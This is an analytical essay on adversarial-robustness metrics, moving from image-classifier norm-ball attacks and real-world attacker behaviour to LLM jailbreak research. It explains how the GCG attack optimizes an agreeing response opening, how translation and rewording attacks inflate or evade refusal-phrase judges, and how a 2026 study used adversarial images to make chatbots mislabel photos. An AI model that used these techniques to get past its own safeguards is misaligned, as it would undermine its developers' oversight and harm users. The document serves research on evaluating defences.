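A defender can't list every attack in advance, so it matters how well training against one attack protects against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on a hundred categories of ImageNet and tested them against eight attacks. Three were bounded by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, and a fourth warped the image. The other four were new, and they added fog, snow or a striped texture, or altered the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The attacker chooses the details of the fog or snow to mislead the network as much as possible.

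To make the attacks comparable, they divided a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training on that same attack had achieved. For attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \ldots, \varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy after training on } A \text{ at } \varepsilon_k}$$

A score of 50 means that the network keeps half as much accuracy as networks trained for that attack. The last column below averages the scores for the six attacks other than L2 and L∞:

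| ε in L∞ training (of 255) | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

L∞ training tripled the score against attacks that the networks had never seen. But choosing a network by its L∞ score would mean picking the one trained at ε = 16, while the one trained at ε = 4 did best against unforeseen attacks. The loss of clean accuracy explains only part of the decline in the unforeseen-attack score at larger ε. Between ε = 8 and ε = 16, clean accuracy fell by about 7% of its value and the score for unforeseen attacks by 11%.

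Training with the L2 norm did better, with a best score of 50.7. Training on L2 and L∞ together took twice as much computation but reached only 50.9. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against the warping attack transferred poorly and sometimes reduced robustness to other changes.

### Average and worst case in MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of test into a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10. It tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types included colour changes, two kinds of warping, and attacks limited by LPIPS or one of the three norms. Like Kang and colleagues' score, its score compares a network with one trained for the particular attack.

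The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score, which counts only the attack on which a network does worst relative to a specialised network, was 3.30. Because the specialised network can't exceed 100% accuracy, the defended network got at most 3.3% of images right under that attack, while random guessing among ten categories would get 10%. The worst case is a harsh standard, because one very strong attack out of 180 can ruin the score, but a specialised network was still at least 30 times as accurate against that attack.

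Different networks also lead on the two scores. The network with the highest average score was trained on all three norms with extra data and had 88.87% clean accuracy. The network with the highest worst-case score was trained with LPIPS and had 72.47% clean accuracy. Warping was the hardest type of attack to resist, and no network averaged above 38.48 against one version of it.

Dai and colleagues also tried the larger networks and extra training images that had produced the big gains on RobustBench. In their main experiment, with LPIPS training, the two smaller networks generally did better than the two larger ones, perhaps because larger networks overfitted to the training attack. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Researchers who followed RobustBench's ranking would therefore have put most of their effort into changes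 that help much less, or not at all, against the worst unfamiliar attack.

### Blur, noise and bad weather

Many harmful changes involve no attacker. The standard tests for these, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 common corruptions to ordinary test images at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as fog, and digital effects such as changed contrast. The corrupted image is usually far from the original in any Lp norm.

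Croce and colleagues set up a separate ranking for corruptions, but by 2021 it had only 15 entries for CIFAR-10, compared with 63 for L∞ and 18 for L2. A network could lead the L∞ ranking without any result for corruptions.

Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps on corrupted images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that L∞ training could strongly reduce accuracy on such images, especially those with fog or altered contrast. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks, particularly those trained with L2, tended to do better on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C.

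The choice of ε explains part of the disagreement. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, point out that earlier studies had mostly taken robust networks as they found them, with whatever ε their developers had used. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 at different limits:

| Training | Accuracy on corrupted images |
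|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.5% |
| L∞, ε = 1/255 | 82.7% |
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 73.8% |

A small amount of adversarial training considerably improved accuracy on corrupted images, but the benefit disappeared at the leaderboard's perturbation limit. According to Kireev and colleagues, training at a large ε lowers accuracy on clean images, and with it accuracy on corrupted ones. The larger networks on RobustBench lose less clean accuracy, which may be why Croce's group did see a benefit at 8/255.

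Adding random noise to half of the training images worked better than adversarial training, though, giving 85.0% accuracy compared with 83.4% for the best L2 training by Kireev and colleagues. On the hundred-category version of ImageNet, adversarial training with even the best choice of ε raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

### Several attack types at once

Recent work often reports union accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under every one of several attacks. *S2O* points out that this can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. It is usually lower, because different attacks fool the network on different images.

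Accuracy against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together is low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised subnetworks and chooses among them for each image. Under these attacks, it classifies 18.23% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On a hundred categories of ImageNet, it reaches 39.65%, up from 37.52%.

Researchers don't agree on what "union" means. *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of a network's accuracies under L∞ and L2 attacks. Suppose a network has 50% accuracy under one and 70% under the other. The average is 60%, but the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks is at most 50% and could be as low as 20%. Anyone who compares the two kinds of figure will think the averaged one shows more robustness.

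Much of this work concerns how to divide training between attacks, since improving a network's resistance to one attack often weakens its resistance to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes the main options. Some methods pick an attack at random for each step, with fixed probabilities. Others train more often on the attack that the network currently resists least. Still others run all the attacks and combine their gradients, which takes more computation.

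*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 networks also face spatial and other changes outside the norm balls. Union accuracy over three norms can't reveal such a gap. The one-pixel shift in the example above lies outside all three balls that *S2O* uses, so a network could have perfect union accuracy and still fail on it.

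## Did the measured problem match what attackers do?

Real attackers, such as spammers, malware writers and thieves, have no reason to stay inside a norm ball unless something forces them to. They work under their own limits. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues sorted those limits into five kinds to see which resembled the rules that most defence papers used.

### Five kinds of freedom

Their scheme depends on what must stay the same after the attack and whether the attacker can choose the starting input.

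| Kind of attack | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Starts from a random input, and nobody may be able to tell the altered version from it | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving change | Starts from a given input, and may alter it visibly if the content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Non-suspicious input | May submit anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned person in disguise passing a face-recognition camera and a guard |
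| Content-constrained input | May submit anything that carries the payload | Email spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | May submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The disguise example is hypothetical, but the others have happened or been demonstrated. People who pirate boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks. Viewers can see the changes but don't mind, because they want the stream to stay up.

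In many of these cases, a subtler change would help the attacker, who could deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone noticed. But if it fails, the attacker can use a cruder change or start from a different input.

Robust accuracy is an average over randomly drawn test images, so how well it measures protection depends on whether the attacker can choose the starting image. The best network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy, so an attacker who has to alter one particular photograph will usually fail. An attacker who can use any photograph needs about four tries on average. They may not need to alter anything, because the same network misclassifies about one unaltered image in sixteen. Gilmer and colleagues call using such an image the "test set attack", and point out that any defence that lowers clean accuracy makes it easier.

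Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, partly disagreed. He argued in the same paper that the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He recommended choosing between networks by estimating how often attackers will turn up. If a share $q$ of all inputs comes from attackers, then

$$\text{expected accuracy} = (1-q) \times \text{clean accuracy} + q \times \text{robust accuracy}$$

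The ordinary network on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. By this formula, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues beats it only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. For the 2024 record holder, the threshold is about 1.5%. That is a large practical improvement if attackers stay within the norm ball.

### Stop signs, malware and faces

Defence papers often mentioned a vandal who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works against every network, in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway, because wind blows signs over and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them.

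The malware example fails for a different reason. At least two papers defended malware detectors against attackers who start with a random malicious file and change a few of the features that the detector measures. But malware authors write the whole program and can change anything that doesn't stop it from working. They already produce viruses that encrypt their payload and vary the code that decrypts it.

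For face recognition, papers cited a study in which specially printed glasses made a system mistake the wearer for someone else. If a guard is watching the entrance, the attacker would do better with a prosthetic disguise that also fools the guard, and if nobody is watching, the attacker doesn't need to be subtle.

Gilmer and colleagues presented these scenarios as rough sketches, without claiming to know the systems in detail. Evtimov and colleagues had better information because they had full access to their own organisation's machine-learning systems, which had millions of users. They often found weaknesses in the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs, and more accurate models would not have fixed these weaknesses. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded on their first attempt, so the team suggested that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs.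 Although Evtimov had earlier co-written a well-known study of stickers that make networks misread stop signs, his team concluded that the most commonly studied adversarial examples were not a significant concern for deployed systems.

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a defence built for the norm ball also helped against these other attackers. They attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, requiring only that people could still read the digit. When they changed background pixels and left the strokes alone, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image fooled the network after a median of six tries, without any knowledge of how it worked. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about their paper, compares the norm ball to the ground lit by a streetlight, where researchers had thoroughly shown that the key was missing,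 although it lay just outside the light.

### What security researchers studied

Four years later, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared research with practice more systematically. The team, which included people from Meta and the security company Norton, read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021.

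| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Studied only deep learning | 89% |
| Proposed attacks, not defences | 72% |
| Tested on images | 63% |
| Studied evasion, where the attacker alters inputs to a trained model | 52% |
| Did not mention costs | 27% |
| Experimented on real machine-learning systems | 20% |
| Tested on malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5% |

Malware and phishing are central topics at security conferences, so 5% is surprisingly low. *FRAME* (2025), which proposes a method for assessing such risks, used a different set of publications, of which 56% were on computer vision and 21% on cybersecurity. Neither count shows how many papers used a norm ball, and the 88 papers also include work on stealing models and private data.

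The counts don't prove that a metric drew researchers to images, either. Researchers may have chosen images because anyone can download a set of photographs, while companies rarely let outsiders test their spam filters. Apruzzese and colleagues think easier access to commercial systems would narrow the gap, and urge companies to publish at least rough diagrams of how their systems work.

### A social network, phishing pages and a competition

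Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook handles spam as an example of what attackers face. An attacker who wants to post a pornographic image with a link has to get past four layers of defence:

1. **Automation.** Facebook checks whether a program is doing the posting. This also stops attacks that send many test images in a short time.
2. **Access.** It looks for fake accounts, stolen accounts and stolen permissions.
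3. **Activity.** It looks for accounts that behave like spammers, for example by acting too fast.
4. **Application.** Only here does it examine the content, with tools such as the deep networks that detect nudity.

A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer of the system was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. Robust accuracy would describe only one classifier in the last layer. An attacker could fool that classifier and still fail, or succeed without fooling it.

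The second case concerns web pages that imitate a company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company ran its detector on hundreds of thousands of pages and got uncertain results for 9,174 that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two members of the team reviewed these pages and stopped about halfway through, when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers used simple tricks, sometimes several on one page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the name on 16.

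This is good evidence that simple tricks confuse a commercial detector, but weak evidence that nobody used gradient attacks. The sample left out every page the detector had confidently accepted, which is where the most successful attacks would be. Two people looking at screenshots would also miss a change too small to see. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the attackers made any given page.

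The third case is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The pages had to look the same in a browser. Four teams succeeded with every page, so the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had sent to the detectors, a common measure of cost in research on black-box attacks:

| Place | Queries | Day of the final submission |
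|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

The winners' attack used about half as many queries as the third-place attack. But one person had finished the third-place attack in 12 days, while the winners were a team of two who finished on the last day. The fourth team probably automated most of its work. A real phisher might well prefer either of these attacks to the winners'. Calendar days exaggerate the winners' effort, since they had waited to see how others did. They wrote that they had considered copying the detectors' behaviour, which takes many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw how few the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt the timing in this account. If the account is broadly right, the scoring rule changed the winners' choice of method.

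Apruzzese and colleagues also reprint a 2022 Twitter exchange between Battista Biggio, a pioneer of the field, and staff at the security company Sophos. Konstantin Berlin, Sophos's head of AI, argued that calculating an adversarial example takes an attacker far less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale. Biggio agreed that Lp norms weren't much use for malware, but defended the research, saying it makes attackers' work harder and shows that models aren't learning what people expect.

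### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft staff asked 28 organisations which attack on machine learning would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose the physical-world version. One security analyst said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" compared with malware and targeted phishing emails.

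Each organisation could name only one attack, so the low count for adversarial examples doesn't mean the others thought them harmless. None of the 28 organisations made cars or drones, which may explain their lack of concern about physical attacks. Only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Poisoning may have been named most often partly because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages.

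Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had actually met. About 17% said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but many of these incidents turned out to be data breaches, stolen computing power or too vague to classify. Only five people described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of the five described poisoning, including one case in which workers who feared for their jobs sabotaged the labels on training data. The other three described evasion:

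- One reported job seekers who gamed a recruitment system.
- Two reported self-driving cars that misread images, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

The survey therefore contains one fairly clear case of deliberate evasion, and it did not involve small pixel changes. Among participants who explained why evasion was irrelevant to them, 11 said that attackers couldn't reach the inputs and 7 doubted that anyone would want to. Participants who knew more about adversarial machine learning worried more about individual attacks. They may understand the danger better, or studying a threat may make it seem more likely.

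Grosse's *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a later survey of 271 practitioners, found that outsiders often have less access to models and training data than researchers assume, but that all six kinds of attack setting it examined did occur in practice. Practical datasets also often have fewer features than those in research, so attacks that add up many tiny changes have fewer features to change. A loan application, for example, may have only 30 entries.

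Public records contain few incidents of adversarial attacks on machine learning. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Victims may not notice or report an attack, so such counts are a minimum.

### A use for invisible changes

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026) described a situation in which attackers have a real reason to make changes that people can't see. Social media users now ask chatbots whether a picture is genuine, and shoppers ask them which product to buy. Both assume the chatbot sees what they see. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the chatbot may describe something else, and its answer lends authority to the attacker's claim. A sticker or a crude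 edit would warn the user that the picture had been changed.

Zhang and colleagues used PGD with the familiar limit of 8/255 for most of their tests. They computed the changes on publicly available image models, then showed the altered pictures to commercial chatbots whose parameters they didn't know. In one test they altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, such as the Moon landing, and asked six leading models of the time whether the events were real. The share of answers calling the events fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

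In another test, the researchers altered photographs of ten celebrities and politicians. Four models failed to recognise the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in only 22% to 54%. The researchers left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because these models refuse to identify people in pictures.

The attack has limits. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed changes of up to 32/255 because the chatbots could read the words. In long answers, the chatbots sometimes mentioned the object they had mistaken the picture for, which an attentive user might notice. Some changes were visible at high resolution. The researchers also chose suitable pictures by hand, as a real attacker would.

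This is the best answer so far to the claim that nobody needs an indistinguishable change, but it doesn't quite fit the standard rules. The attacker chooses the picture, and most users have no original to compare it with. The attacker only needs some of them to notice nothing odd. In the five-part scheme, that is closer to a non-suspicious input than to an indistinguishable change.

Average robustness may offer little protection. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test many versions privately before posting one. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries.

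Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the attack themselves and discuss its use by real attackers only as a possibility. In the large incident they mention, from late 2025, users prompted Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to generate millions of sexual deepfakes. Nothing in the paper suggests that those users needed adversarial examples.

### The case for norm-bounded research

Critics of the norm ball judge it mainly by how closely it resembles real attacks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend it on other grounds in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, but concede that its practical impact is unclear. Companies deploy vulnerable models anyway, and few use certified defences.

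Defenders of the norm ball see resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement. Small changes are among the harmless changes a robust network must handle, so a network that fails on them can't be robust in any broader sense. Methods for the norm ball can also carry over to other problems. A rotated photograph may be far from the original in pixel distance, but the angles between −30 and 30 degrees form a small ball in one dimension, and researchers can search it or prove properties of it with similar tools.

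Meeting a minimum requirement may bring little progress towards the larger goal, though the results are mixed. The L∞ training that Kang's group tested helped against unfamiliar attacks, but the best MNIST network had no defence against a changed background.

The norm ball also makes it possible to prove robustness, because it has an exact formula and nobody can write one for "still looks like a cat". A second network could judge whether two pictures look alike, but an attacker could fool that network too, so any proof that relied on it would be worthless. Mangal and colleagues argue that norm-based certificates can end the contest between attackers and defenders, because no later attack within the limit can overturn them. A deployed system could check each input as it arrives and decline to answer when it can't find a proof. The altered digits remain a problem, since a certificate protects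 the original label even when the alteration has made that label wrong.

A fixed limit also makes claims easy to refute, which is how researchers exposed so many weak defences. Gilmer and colleagues suggested testing defences on kinds of harmless change that the developers hadn't used in training. Such tests would be closer to real attacks, but somebody would still have to choose the changes.

Another reason for the research would hold even if nobody ever attacked an image classifier. Mangal and colleagues imagine a network that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. It has learned that tennis balls often appear with dogs, but they aren't what makes an animal a dog. An adversarial example reveals a similar fault, because a change that means nothing to people alters the network's answer. Mangal and colleagues also cite findings that robust networks are easier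 to interpret and adapt better to new tasks.

Finally, the lack of attacks today may only mean that attackers have easier options. If companies close those off, attackers may turn to gradient-based attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule this out. The chatbot attack supports the argument, since few people in 2018 could have planned for social networks where users ask an AI to check photographs. Goodfellow wrote that year that basic research on small changes might later matter for security.

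But the same argument could justify preparing for almost any attack, so anyone making it also needs a reason to expect this one. Predictions of such attacks have a poor record. In 2020 the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The evidence that Apruzzese and colleagues collected at the end of 2022 gives no sign of a share anywhere near that.

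### An unrealistic problem or a misdescribed one?

Critics said that attackers don't use small pixel changes, and that researchers cited security as a reason to study them when it wasn't a good one. Either criticism could be true without the other, because a researcher can study an unrealistic problem and describe it accurately, or work on a real danger and justify the work with a bad example.

The first accusation was largely fair when Gilmer's group made it. The group's scenarios, the practitioners' reports and the phishing pages all suggest that attackers use cruder methods, although none of this evidence would reliably reveal a subtle attack. The accusation is less fair now that a standard attack with the standard limit works on chatbots that people trust.

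Gilmer and colleagues found that papers with a security motive only occasionally mentioned real-world examples and almost never discussed them at length. They knew of no applied work that used the standard rules to secure a real system. The habit has continued in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, which describes pixel-level changes as "real-world threats in safety-critical applications".

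This shows that some papers made claims their experiments couldn't support, but not how many did. Gilmer and colleagues quoted examples and deliberately left out work with other motives, and neither they nor Apruzzese's group counted how often papers overstated the danger. The examples also don't show bad faith, since researchers may have believed that stop signs were at risk.

The chatbot attack doesn't justify those earlier claims. A paper that tested small photographs at 8/255 and cited car crashes still gave the wrong reason for its work, even if its method later proved relevant to something else. Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers either start from a real system and its likely attackers or present their work as a contribution to machine learning. The second option would have let them keep the norm ball and the experiments and drop only the claim about security.

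## How did attack success rate become the headline number for language models?

Chatbot users can type whatever they like, so a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original input. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a retrospective by the security company Gray Swan, traces the field's turn to language models to when millions of people began using systems that accepted arbitrary input and had safeguards against certain requests. Researchers who had spent years on pixel changes now had a more plausible attacker to study.

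Their methods didn't carry over easily. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't change a token by 8/255 and has to swap it for another, which readers will notice. Attacks on text classifiers therefore had to use synonyms or other substitutions that kept the meaning.

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published an automated attack that worked on chatbots, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. One co-author, Nicholas Carlini, had broken many image defences, and earlier that year his team had failed to find reliable automatic attacks on chatbots. Zou and colleagues argued that jailbreaks were a cleaner problem than attacks on text classifiers because no change to a prompt should make a model produce harmful content. They therefore saw no need to limit the attacker's changes or to check that the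 prompt kept its meaning. They named attack success rate (ASR), a term long used in image research, as their primary metric.

### A list, an attack and a test

Zou and colleagues made AdvBench to measure attack success. It contains 500 harmful strings that the attacker must get the model to output word for word, and about 500 harmful requests, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. They wrote 100 strings and 50 requests by hand, then generated the rest by repeatedly showing five examples to a language model without safety training and asking it for ten more.

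Their attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches automatically for text to add to a request. A search needs a number to improve, and nobody has a formula for "harmful answer". Zou and colleagues used the probability that the response opens by agreeing to the request, because a model that has begun to agree usually carries on. If the agreeing opening consists of tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_H$, the loss is

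$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

If each token in a ten-token opening has a probability of 0.5, the whole opening has a probability of about 0.1% and a loss (its negative log-probability) of 6.9. At 0.9 per token, the probability is 35% and the loss is 1.05. Researchers could optimize this loss, as they had optimized cross-entropy with PGD.

On 100 requests that the search had not used, a single added text succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 84% of the time against Meta's Llama-2-7B. The best earlier method also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2.

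Zou and colleagues wrote that deciding whether a response was a reasonable attempt might take human judgment. In practice, the test that other researchers took from AdvBench was a search for refusal phrases, as Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe in *HarmBench*. *GuidedBench* (2025) gives the rule for such tests: if any phrase on a list appears in the response, the jailbreak failed, and otherwise it succeeded. With a list that contains "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", the test works like this:

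| Response to a harmful request | Phrase test | Did the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" | Attack failed | No |
| A paragraph about gardening | Attack succeeded | No |
| Full instructions, then "I cannot condone this" | Attack failed | Yes |

When Mazeika and colleagues gave the AdvBench test random harmless paragraphs, it judged only 28% of them correctly and counted the rest as jailbreaks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that attacks that translate requests into less common languages have a success rate of 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with a stricter judge. A list of English phrases probably misses refusals and nonsense in other languages.

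GCG also optimizes for something close to what the test measures. It makes the model more likely to open by agreeing, and a response that opens this way is less likely to contain a refusal. An attack could therefore raise its score without getting the model to give any more help with harmful requests.

### How far the package spread

Other researchers adopted the list and the attack more readily than the phrase test. Mazeika and colleagues compared ten papers on automated attacks, including the one that introduced GCG, and found at least nine different ways of measuring success. Their table gives these counts:

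- Four of the ten used AdvBench or a part of it.
- Five of the other nine compared their own method with GCG.
- Only two, including the GCG paper, used phrase matching. Most of the others had a language model or a trained classifier judge the responses.

Mazeika's group chose these papers to show the need for a standard, so they aren't a random sample. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives by early 2026, though a paper can cite a list without using it.

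*Graph of Attacks* (2025) explains that its researchers wanted to compare their method with GCG, but GCG's prompts were unavailable and would have taken a lot of compute to regenerate. They instead used 50 AdvBench requests that two earlier attack papers, PAIR and TAP, had used. Researchers had kept to the 8/255 perturbation limit for a similar reason. With 50 requests, each one changes the attack success rate by two percentage points.

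The package probably made some kinds of paper easier to write. Someone with a new automated attack could run it on a public model with a public list of requests and report a higher percentage, and someone with a defence could use the same list to report a lower one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that most jailbreak papers claim high effectiveness, often close to 100%. Handwritten prompts were harder to fit into this format because the result depends on who writes them. In the GCG paper, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the attack had failed with GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

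But I know of no count of jailbreak papers by type before and after July 2023, so I am only inferring the package's effect on what people studied. Researchers also had another reason to automate, since collecting prompts by hand is slow. Popular chatbots would have drawn researchers to jailbreaks regardless of the metric.

### What the score left out

ASR usually doesn't measure whether the dangerous instructions a model gives would work, sometimes for a good reason. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if the model clearly tries to comply, even if the code it writes has errors. Otherwise a model could look safe because it is incompetent. They saw this with requests for copyrighted text, where only exact reproduction counted. Attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text. But when any attempt counts, ASR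 doesn't measure how much an attacker gains.

The answer may also be freely available. One member of Mazeika's group spent ten minutes on Google for each of 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and found what was needed for half of them. The figure is rough because it comes from one person and 20 requests, but an attack that succeeds on such requests may give the attacker little they couldn't have found anyway.

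Most of the standard tests also send one prompt and judge one response. Luo and Han (2026) defend this choice in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, arguing that techniques that work in one turn remain usable in longer conversations. But an attacker with several turns can also build up to a request gradually, which single-prompt tests don't capture. In October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* still covered only single prompts and excluded models that use tools. Convenience is a likely reason, since testers can send the same list of prompts to every model, whereas in a conversation the attacker's next message depends on the model's last reply.

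Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench also has many redundant requests, with over 45% nearly identical to at least one other and over 11% almost exact copies. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 of the 520 requests mention bombs, while some large-scale dangers, such as making biological weapons, are missing. An attack that worked on only those 24 requests would have an ASR of 4.6%, the same as if it had found 24 different weaknesses instead of one.

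### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in February 2024 to replace the nine ways of measuring with one. It has 510 requests, while most earlier tests had fewer than 100 distinct ones. Two hundred resemble AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 110 come with an image, and 100 come with a passage of specific background information. The last group addresses the objection about free availability, because questions about particular supplied documents are hard to look up. The ten-minute searches failed for all 20 that the researcher tried. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on this group than on the standard requests, so AdvBench may have understated the risk from the requests that matter most.

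The new list also had much less repetition. Using a looser threshold than for the near-copies, Golchin and Wetter found that about 89% of AdvBench requests had a fairly close match elsewhere on the list, compared with 16% of HarmBench requests. In a sample of school maths problems the same size as HarmBench, the share was 3.5%.

HarmBench also fixed the length of responses at 512 tokens. Earlier papers had not agreed on a length. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model generated could shift ASR by up to 30% under phrase matching, which counts an attack as failed if the response contains any listed phrase. If the model's output is deterministic, a longer response contains all the text of a shorter one, so generating more tokens can lower the measured ASR but never raise it. HarmBench replaced the phrase list with a trained classifier.

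PAIR and TAP used the same judge inside the attack and in the final test, so they could adapt to its scoring. HarmBench therefore uses one classifier for developing attacks and another for scoring them. It also splits its requests into 100 for development and 410 for testing. This separation matters less for robust accuracy, because an image's label doesn't depend on a judge that an attack could fool.

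Under these rules, Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attacks on 33 models. No attack worked well on every model, and all the models were vulnerable to at least one attack. Within a model family, larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones.

They also tried adversarial training, the method that had worked best on images, by repeatedly attacking a model with GCG during training and teaching it to refuse. GCG's success rate on the resulting model was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-7B. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently, such as PAIR and TAP. Image researchers had seen something similar when they trained models against changes bounded by one norm and tested them on other kinds of change.

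### JailbreakBench

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) brought the leaderboard over from image research. Five of RobustBench's eight creators were among JailbreakBench's authors, and they built the new website from RobustBench's code.

JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 55 are original, 18 come from AdvBench, and 27 come from HarmBench and a related competition. Earlier lists contained duplicates and impossible requests, so JailbreakBench checked that each request was distinct and that a model could fulfil it with text. It also asked people who submitted attacks to include their prompts, because many earlier papers had withheld theirs and other researchers could not reliably reproduce their results.

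Chao and colleagues chose their judge of attack success by testing candidates on 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, which three experts had labelled, and 100 harmless examples. Phrase matching agreed with the labels only 56% of the time, while the language model they chose agreed 90.7% of the time. Competitors may not use that judge in their own attacks or defences.

Correcting the list of requests and the judge greatly lowered the scores. When GCG searched separately for each request, it succeeded against Llama-2-7B on 56% of requests in the original paper, 31.8% in HarmBench and 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures mainly to harder requests and a more cautious judge. Other settings, including response length, also differed, so these figures don't show how much each correction contributed.

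JailbreakBench's entry rules are much looser than RobustBench's. RobustBench had excluded defences that its standard attack couldn't test reliably. Chao and colleagues had no such attack and accepted any attack or defence, with any level of access to the model. A defence's score depends on which attacks people have tried, and the first defences faced only prompts that had worked on the undefended models. Chao and colleagues called this possibly the simplest test and warned that it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR.

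Neither JailbreakBench nor HarmBench became the single standard that AutoAttack had been for images. Luo and Han, for example, combine JailbreakBench's requests with HarmBench's judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used methods of judging responses, based on different definitions of success.

### Models that refuse too much

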